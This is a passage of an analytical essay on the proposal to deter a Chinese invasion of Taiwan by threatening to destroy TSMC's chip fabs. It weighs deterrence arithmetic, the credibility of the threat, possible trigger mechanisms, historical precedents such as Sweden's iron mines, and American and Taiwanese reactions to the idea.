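The rest of the package can lower the threshold too. If Beijing were certain of losing another 30 to resistance and sanctions, the threshold would drop from two thirds to about 42 percent. This is why McKinney and Harris can say without contradiction that no single punishment would work but that all of them together might.

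The threat can also fail when Beijing fully believes it. If restraint harms China by 20, losing the fabs must harm it by more than 80 to deter an invasion. At 70, Beijing would invade even if it were certain that the fabs would be destroyed. If Taiwan declared independence, raising the harm from restraint to 100, even a certain harm of 120 from losing the fabs would not deter Beijing.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and Cliff doubts that anyone outside China could work them out. He reasons that China already has most of the material benefits of unification, including trade and travel across the strait, so its further gains would be largely symbolic. He also objects to treating a government as one rational person, since leaders may protect their own power at the country's expense. The example can therefore show which changes would help deterrence, but not whether the threat is big enough.

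### How much China would lose

The 2021 article supported its case by citing that only 6 percent of the chips used in China in 2020 were Chinese-made. The domestic share has since risen to about 30 percent, so losing TSMC would now hurt China less.

In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris recognized the problem. They wrote that China could replace most of TSMC's simpler chips and was losing access to the advanced ones anyway: "Soon, nothing will be left to take away." They still recommended threatening "scorched tech", but as a stopgap until Taiwan had a stronger reserve force and the United States had more bombers and submarines. McKinney and Hinck's later book, *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2025), also favors a series of modest changes in both countries over any radical solution.

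The reason for threatening the fabs had also changed. In the 2022 debate, Harris insisted that he and McKinney had never claimed China wanted Taiwan for its chips. By 2024 they were warning that China might seize the fabs as a prize. In that case, the threat to destroy them would deter China by making conquest less valuable. In the worked example, the value of conquest would fall below 100, and the loss of 120 would matter less.

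Captured fabs would be worth little to Beijing if it couldn't run them, so this version of the threat works only if Beijing believes it could. McKinney and Harris think it might. They say 10 percent of Taiwan's expert chip workforce has already moved to China, and that a conqueror could bribe or coerce many of the others.

Chan and Cliff argue that the chip loss is small compared with everything else China would lose in a war. Cliff pointed out in 2022 that Chinese exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. Chan thought Beijing would worry more about food and fuel than about chips. Their argument is strongest for a war that includes the United States, because such a war would end most of that trade. The broken nest strategy is meant for a war that the United States stays out of, where the fabs might be a larger share of China's losses. But the strategy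 also includes broad sanctions, and if those worked, they would cause much of the damage even without the destruction of the fabs.

Other countries would suffer too. McKinney said in 2021 that the costs to the world economy would fall "principally to China", but this is doubtful because China accounted for only a small part of TSMC's sales. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, many of the biggest American companies, from Apple to General Motors, would struggle to produce anything without Taiwanese chips.

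Taiwan would lose the center of its economy. McKinney and Harris reply that even this would be far less devastating for its people than a great-power war on and around the island. That is probably true, but after a successful invasion the Taiwanese would suffer both occupation and a ruined economy.

Beijing may even welcome the damage to the United States, as in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's scenario. In 2024, McKinney and Harris described how China could use their own idea against the United States. If China could make enough ordinary chips for itself while the United States still depended on Taiwan, Beijing might threaten to destroy TSMC to force a political settlement on Washington. China has already moved closer to that position by expanding its production of ordinary chips.

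### Whether Beijing would accept the loss

CFR argues that if China attacks, it will have accepted the economic consequences. This is true almost by definition, but deterrence is supposed to influence the earlier decision about whether to attack.

Chan said that Xi Jinping had knowingly damaged the economy for political ends, through the crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private education, and through the COVID restrictions. These cases show that Xi will give up some growth to strengthen the party's control, but not that he would do so without limit. He abandoned the COVID restrictions in December 2022, after protests and heavy economic damage.

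McKinney and Harris anticipated the objection. They grant that China might one day invade regardless of the cost, but think it would be wrong to base American policy on the belief that its leaders are irrational. Beijing has core interests besides Taiwan, including economic development and domestic stability, and the party has promised to modernize the country by 2035 and make it a great power by 2049. They argue that an invasion followed by the whole package of punishments would put those goals out of reach. Harris also cited a *New York Times* report in which US intelligence officials said Xi was concerned about access to Taiwanese chips.

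Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau, in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (2022), found a weakness in this reply. Chinese leaders who needed to take Taiwan in order to stay in power could rationally invade. If conquest were worth 150 instead of 100 in the worked example, Beijing could weigh every loss correctly and still attack, knowing it would lose the fabs. McKinney and Harris make a good case that Chinese leaders weigh their losses, but it is much less clear that these losses would be large enough to deter an invasion.

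### Destroying the fabs or cutting them off

CFR mainly objects that destroying the fabs is unnecessary, because Washington could disable them by barring American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supporting them. Chan added that the fighting might wreck them anyway, since TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu is about seven miles from a possible landing area. Harris replied that certain destruction would deter better than a chance of accidental damage.

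If the fabs would stop anyway, the threat adds only the difference between a temporary loss and a lasting one. Suppose that China would lose 50 from a stoppage of a few years and 120 if the fabs were gone for good. Conquest brings the loss of 50 either way, so the threat adds 70. Beijing would now invade only if it put the chance of destruction below about 43 percent. This threshold is lower than two thirds because the expected stoppage already deters China somewhat. If China would lose more than 80 from the stoppage alone, that would be enough to deter the invasion, and the threat would be redundant.

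CFR's two main arguments serve different purposes. If Beijing would ignore the loss of the fabs, cutting off their supplies would not deter an invasion either, and would only keep China from profiting afterward. Anyone who wants to deter China has to believe that economic losses matter to it, in which case the extra 70 might matter too.

CFR also calls the threat counterproductive. In early 2023 Chinese state media and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". CFR fears that such talk will make the Taiwanese distrust the United States and become less willing to resist. CFR shows that Beijing used the idea as propaganda, but gives no evidence that the propaganda changed anyone's mind. The risk still seems real, because the strategy depends on the Taiwanese fighting hard for their island while their own side threatens to destroy its most successful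 company.

Mendis and Yau would rather threaten China with a chip embargo. They argue that destroying TSMC would hurt Taiwan more than China, which could buy chips from Samsung, and would deprive Taiwan's military of chips for its missiles. The Samsung argument is weak if South Korea joins the sanctions, as McKinney and Harris propose. The missile argument is also weak if the war is short, because Taiwan would fight mostly with weapons it had already built. They also warn about striking mainland fabs, which is a more serious objection because Taiwan would have to justify attacks on civilian factories under the laws of war.

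However, Mendis and Yau say that the threat of sanctions and embargoes failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, which counts against proposals to use an embargo as a deterrent.

McKinney and Harris already propose an embargo, so the disagreement is about whether to add demolition. Demolition would guard against foreign governments soon lifting the embargo. But an embargo alone would give those governments something to offer China in return for a withdrawal. It would also leave Taiwan with its fabs if the invasion failed, which blowing them up when the landings began would not.

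## Who would destroy the factories, and whether Beijing would believe it

If China invaded, the threat to destroy the fabs would already have failed, and Taiwan would have to decide whether to carry it out. Destroying them would not make the invading force withdraw. It would ruin the industry Taiwan would most need if it won the war, and leave its people poorer under occupation if it lost. Chinese leaders can see this too, and may expect Taipei to leave the fabs intact.

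McKinney and Harris acknowledged in 2021 that deterrence would fail if China suspected that Taipei would not follow through. They wanted Chinese leaders to "absolutely believe" the threat. In the worked example above, Beijing would only have to put the chance of destruction at two thirds, or at about 43 percent if it already expected a long stoppage. It would be hard to convince Beijing of even a 43 percent chance, because carrying out the threat would hurt Taiwan so badly.

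Taipei would want to keep the fabs while it still hoped to win the war, but if defeat became certain, it might prefer to destroy them rather than let China have them. The threat is therefore most believable just before a surrender. By then, though, Chinese troops might already hold the fabs or have killed the people who could give the order.

### Who would control the trigger

The 2021 article suggests an automatic mechanism that would go off "once an invasion was confirmed". In a podcast that December, McKinney described it as a device that would destroy the equipment inside the fabs. If nobody could stop the device, it would go off even if Taipei changed its mind.

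But somebody has to confirm the invasion, and McKinney and Harris do not say who. If that is the president, the president's reluctance matters again. If it is a general or a TSMC manager, Beijing can try to bribe, threaten or kill that person. McKinney says Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels partly inspired the proposal. In them, Earth holds off an alien invasion by threatening to expose both worlds to destruction. In the last volume, the aliens attack as soon as the power to carry out the threat passes to someone they correctly expect not to use it.

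Leaving the decision to sensors would remove the human weakness but create a risk of accidents. A system triggered by losing contact with a fab would be especially dangerous, because Taiwan has frequent earthquakes that could cut the connection. If the chance of a false alarm setting off the device were only 1 percent a year, the risk of Taiwan destroying its own industry by mistake would be nearly 10 percent over the decade that McKinney and Harris had in mind.

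Safeguards against accidents also make the device less likely to work in a real invasion. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Taiwan has armed it in time, a 90 percent chance that it survives Chinese strikes and sabotage, and an 80 percent chance that everyone who has to confirm the attack does so. The chance that it works is then about 65 percent, just under the two-thirds threshold. These numbers are invented too, but a few modest doubts like these could be enough to make the threat fail.

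A mass landing on Taiwan's main island would clearly count as an invasion. Seizing Kinmen, a small Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast, might not. No government would destroy its most valuable company's factories over Kinmen, and Beijing knows it. If Taipei published its threshold for destroying the factories, China would learn how far it could go, but keeping the threshold secret would make the threat vaguer.

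A blockade is harder to handle because it could shut down the fabs without a Chinese landing. Destroying the fabs during a blockade would also remove one of the main reasons for other countries to break it. And if the blockade forced Taipei into a political settlement, the landing meant to trigger the destruction might never happen. Tying the trigger to a landing could therefore lead China to blockade Taiwan instead of leaving it alone.

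By December 2024 McKinney had come to see the reported remote shut-off of the EUV machines as a cleaner method. He argued that it could stop them almost simultaneously without risking an accidental explosion, and that involving ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more credible. He also warned that China might first cut the 15 fiber-optic cables connecting Taiwan to the internet, and he considered Taiwan's satellite backup inadequate. In the same article, however, he argued that a good deterrent must ensure that an invader never gets working fabs. A shut-off that ASML could reverse would not ensure this.

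### Promises that voters might want broken

The 2021 article's second remedy is for Taiwan's leaders to declare in advance that they will not let the industry fall into enemy hands. McKinney and Harris cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer politically at home. Because leaders expect this, their public threats are more believable.

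The threat of punishment by voters would do little to make a promise to destroy the fabs credible. Voters usually punish a leader for looking weak, but many Taiwanese might be relieved if their president broke this promise. If China won, there would be no free election in which to punish anyone. The promise would also have to survive changes of government in Taipei.

Eric Chan made a similar objection in the 2022 podcast debate, saying that the strategy would do significant political damage to any Taiwanese leader who advocated it. He said the lesson of Afghanistan was not to propose military solutions that ignore political realities. He cited no polling, but the reaction in Taiwan suggests he was right.

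In an opinion piece for Taiwan News, McKinney and Harris acknowledged the hostile reception to their proposal. Some critics had accused them of wanting Taiwan to destroy its fabs immediately, which they had never proposed. Others thought the sacrifice too great, and McKinney and Harris replied that some of these critics wanted the United States to declare all-out war on China if it attacked Taiwan. They also pointed out that Taiwan could threaten to destroy the fabs without depending on Washington.

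Taiwanese voters can keep the factories and hope for American help, so they don't have to choose between demolition and a great-power war. A politician who proposed wiring the factories for demolition would be asking them to accept a definite danger at home in return for a deterrent effect that nobody can measure.

### Sweden's iron mines

McKinney and Harris offer one precedent, Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Their source is *A Test of Neutrality* (1960) by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat who had negotiated wartime trade with Germany. He knew the policy firsthand, but also had a personal stake in its reputation.

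German steelmakers depended heavily on Swedish iron ore, so Sweden, like Taiwan, could threaten to spoil something a much stronger neighbor needed. Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in April 1940 but never invaded Sweden.

However, Germany could get the ore without invading. Sweden sold it for most of the war and let German troops cross the country by rail. An invasion would have endangered a supply that Germany already had, while American export controls deny China most of TSMC's best chips even in peacetime. Beijing also claims Taiwan as its own territory, and Germany had no such claim to Sweden.

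Sweden's threat was probably also easier to believe, because wrecking a mine leaves the ore in the ground, while wrecking a fab destroys the machines that hold much of its value. Germany also had other reasons to leave Sweden alone, since its army was busy elsewhere and trade gave it much of what it wanted. Sweden is a better precedent for combining threats with reassurance, as McKinney and Harris recommend, than for threats alone.

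The Dutch East Indies are a less encouraging case. In early 1942 the Dutch wrecked oil installations at Balikpapan, on Borneo, although Japan had threatened reprisals. Japanese troops killed dozens of Europeans there, and Japan had much of the region's oil flowing again by 1943. The Dutch threat to destroy the oil installations did not stop the invasion, but it shows that defenders do sometimes carry out such threats. Doing so may have been easier for the Dutch because they were colonial rulers destroying wealth in someone else's country.

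### What Chan and Cliff wanted instead

In a reply in the Spring 2022 issue of *Parameters*, Chan argued that the punishments were too weak and the reassurances nothing new. He proposed that the United States instead show it could destroy an invasion force and grind the rest of China's military "to dust". He thought McKinney and Harris had designed their strategy for the Communist Party as it was before Xi Jinping, when its leaders cared more about the economy.

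In the podcast debate, Harris asked whether Chan believed that only the threat of national annihilation could deter China. Chan said no, adding that he did not want a massive nuclear strike. He wanted Beijing to expect to lose much of its navy and missile force, along with its supplies of food and fuel, until the party feared for its hold on power. He accepted that this meant threatening a third world war.

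Harris also said that Taiwan's elites already treat the chip industry as a commitment device to bring other countries into a war on Taiwan's side. He and McKinney wanted to use it to deter China from attacking in the first place.

Cliff disagreed with both sides. He thought that threatening the Chinese regime's survival, as Chan proposed, was "hugely escalatory" and could cause the war that McKinney and Harris wanted to avoid. He saw some merit in McKinney and Harris's proposal, because anything that makes an attack more damaging to the attacker helps to deter it. But he thought it would be foolish to rely on punishment alone, and preferred to concentrate on making an invasion fail.

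Cliff's qualified support for the threat assumes that it has no harmful side effects. If it made the Taiwanese less willing to fight, or created a real risk of destroying the factories by accident, it could leave Taiwan less safe even while making an invasion more damaging to China. Chan's alternative has the same credibility problem that led McKinney and Harris to look beyond American forces.

Chan also wrote the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC: Taiwan's Silicon Dagger* (2022), so it is not an independent second opinion. In it he proposes using TSMC against gray-zone pressure, such as the Chinese fishing boats and dredgers that swarm around the Matsu islands. Beijing can deny responsibility for such acts, and Chan wants Taiwan's response to be deniable too. Taiwan could slow TSMC's $2.8 billion expansion in Nanjing or hold back chip exports without admitting that it was retaliating.

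These steps are more credible than demolition because they are small and Taiwan could reverse them. But the Nanjing expansion was for 28-nanometer chips, and China has since built so much capacity for older chips that a delay there would hurt it less. Taipei would also need cooperation from TSMC, a private company that wants to keep its customers. Deniability is another weakness, because Beijing can't learn anything from a delay that it doesn't recognize as retaliation.

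### Whether McKinney and Harris still defend the threat

In *Deterrence Gap* (2024), McKinney and Harris again argued that the best way to remove China's temptation to seize the fabs was for Taiwan to show that it could and would break them first. But they now proposed this only as a stopgap, and were less confident than before that Taiwan would adopt it, conceding that it had shown itself unwilling. They concluded that the silicon shield had become a "Silicon Magnet".

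When ChinaTalk interviewed them about the study that year, they discussed drones, mines and a larger reserve force but did not mention destroying the fabs. Harris did say that Taiwan's own deterrents need not threaten a world war.

McKinney wrote about the subject again that December, this time alone, and declared that "Silicon deterrence is back". He wrote that Taiwan's authorities and ASML seemed to have adopted a modified version of the idea. His evidence, which falls well short of an announced policy, was the anonymously sourced Bloomberg report about the shut-off and remarks from May 2024 in which Taiwan's technology minister implied that such a command could be sent over the internet.

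### If the Americans did it

McKinney stresses that he and Harris never meant the United States to act on its own, but several prominent Americans have since raised the possibility that it might.

Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands. yam News's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news portal, reports that he later clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC. The article also reports that Elbridge Colby, another former official, repeatedly argued for disabling or destroying the company's fabs if China invaded. Colby became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025.

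On May 2, 2023, at a Milken Institute event, the Democratic congressman Seth Moulton mentioned threatening to blow up TSMC as one of the ideas under discussion. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, answered "No, no, no" and said destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that Flournoy seemed willing to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan. He is right that demolition would not account for the whole cost. But such a reaction from a former senior Pentagon official gives Beijing some reason to doubt that Washington would destroy the factories.

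None of these people was announcing government policy. O'Brien was out of office, Colby made his case before he returned to the Pentagon, and Moulton was one member of Congress describing a debate. Colby's appointment gives his opinion more weight but did not make it a government plan.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the factories. In October 2022 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told lawmakers there were no plans to disable the fabs in a war. Even if China got hold of the "golden hen", he said, it would not be able to lay golden eggs. In May 2023, days after Moulton's remarks, the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the industry. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said, as a prediction rather than a threat, that a war would destroy the company along with everything else.

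No government has publicly adopted a plan to destroy the fabs. A secret plan may exist, but it could not deter Beijing unless Beijing knew about it.

An American threat would be more credible than a Taiwanese one in some ways. The United States would not be destroying the center of its own economy. It could wait until Taiwan had fallen and then strike from a distance, so it would not need a device that might go off by accident. It would also have less to lose as more chips come from Arizona.

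But bombing fabs under Chinese control would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and McKinney and Harris designed their strategy to avoid such a war. It could also kill Taiwanese workers. If Washington were willing to fight China, it would do better to fight while Taiwan could still be saved. If it were unwilling, Beijing might not expect it to bomb the fabs.

The threat would also damage Taiwanese trust in the United States. A promise to bomb TSMC after a defeat would suggest that Americans had planned for Taiwan's fall and cared most about what China would gain from it. A Taiwanese government could at least defend its own plan at an election, but Taiwanese voters would have no control over an American one. That may be why Chiu rejected the idea so firmly, although as the minister responsible for protecting Taiwan he would have had to reject it anyway.

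### What Beijing's reactions show

China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal of the 2021 article that December. McKinney says that China-linked sources then ran a long disinformation campaign claiming that the United States intended to blow up TSMC. He says they almost always left out that this would happen only after a Chinese invasion, and that they aimed to divide Taiwan from the United States and discredit the idea.

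In Taiwan News, McKinney and Harris treated Beijing's condemnation as a reason for the Taiwanese to take the proposal seriously. They suggested that Beijing prefers a Taiwan that depends on the United States, because it hopes to keep the Americans out of a war. That is possible, but Beijing would also have condemned the proposal if it found it harmless, because an American plan to wreck Taiwan's best company is excellent propaganda. The reaction shows that Chinese officials noticed the idea and found it useful, but it doesn't show that they feared it.

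A more recent commentary was meant to win over the Taiwanese instead of frightening them. In August 2026, yam News reported on a post by 湖畔看局, a Beijing-based social media account that covers Taiwan affairs. The account proposed three guarantees about TSMC's future after unification. The company would keep its managerial autonomy and its ability to develop technology, it would gain closer access to the mainland market, and smaller firms and ordinary Taiwanese would share in the benefits.

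The account's proposals show that at least some commentators close to Beijing's Taiwan policy want a working TSMC after unification and think there could be one. But the account does not speak for the Chinese government, and its proposals do not show whether Chinese leaders believe the fabs would survive an invasion, or whether losing them would change a decision to attack.

The promises may still affect whether Taiwan would carry out a threat to destroy the fabs. A president making that decision would have to weigh the chance that TSMC's employees could keep their jobs under Chinese rule. After Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong, many Taiwanese would distrust a guarantee of autonomy, but engineers and officials who believed it might refuse to help with the demolition.
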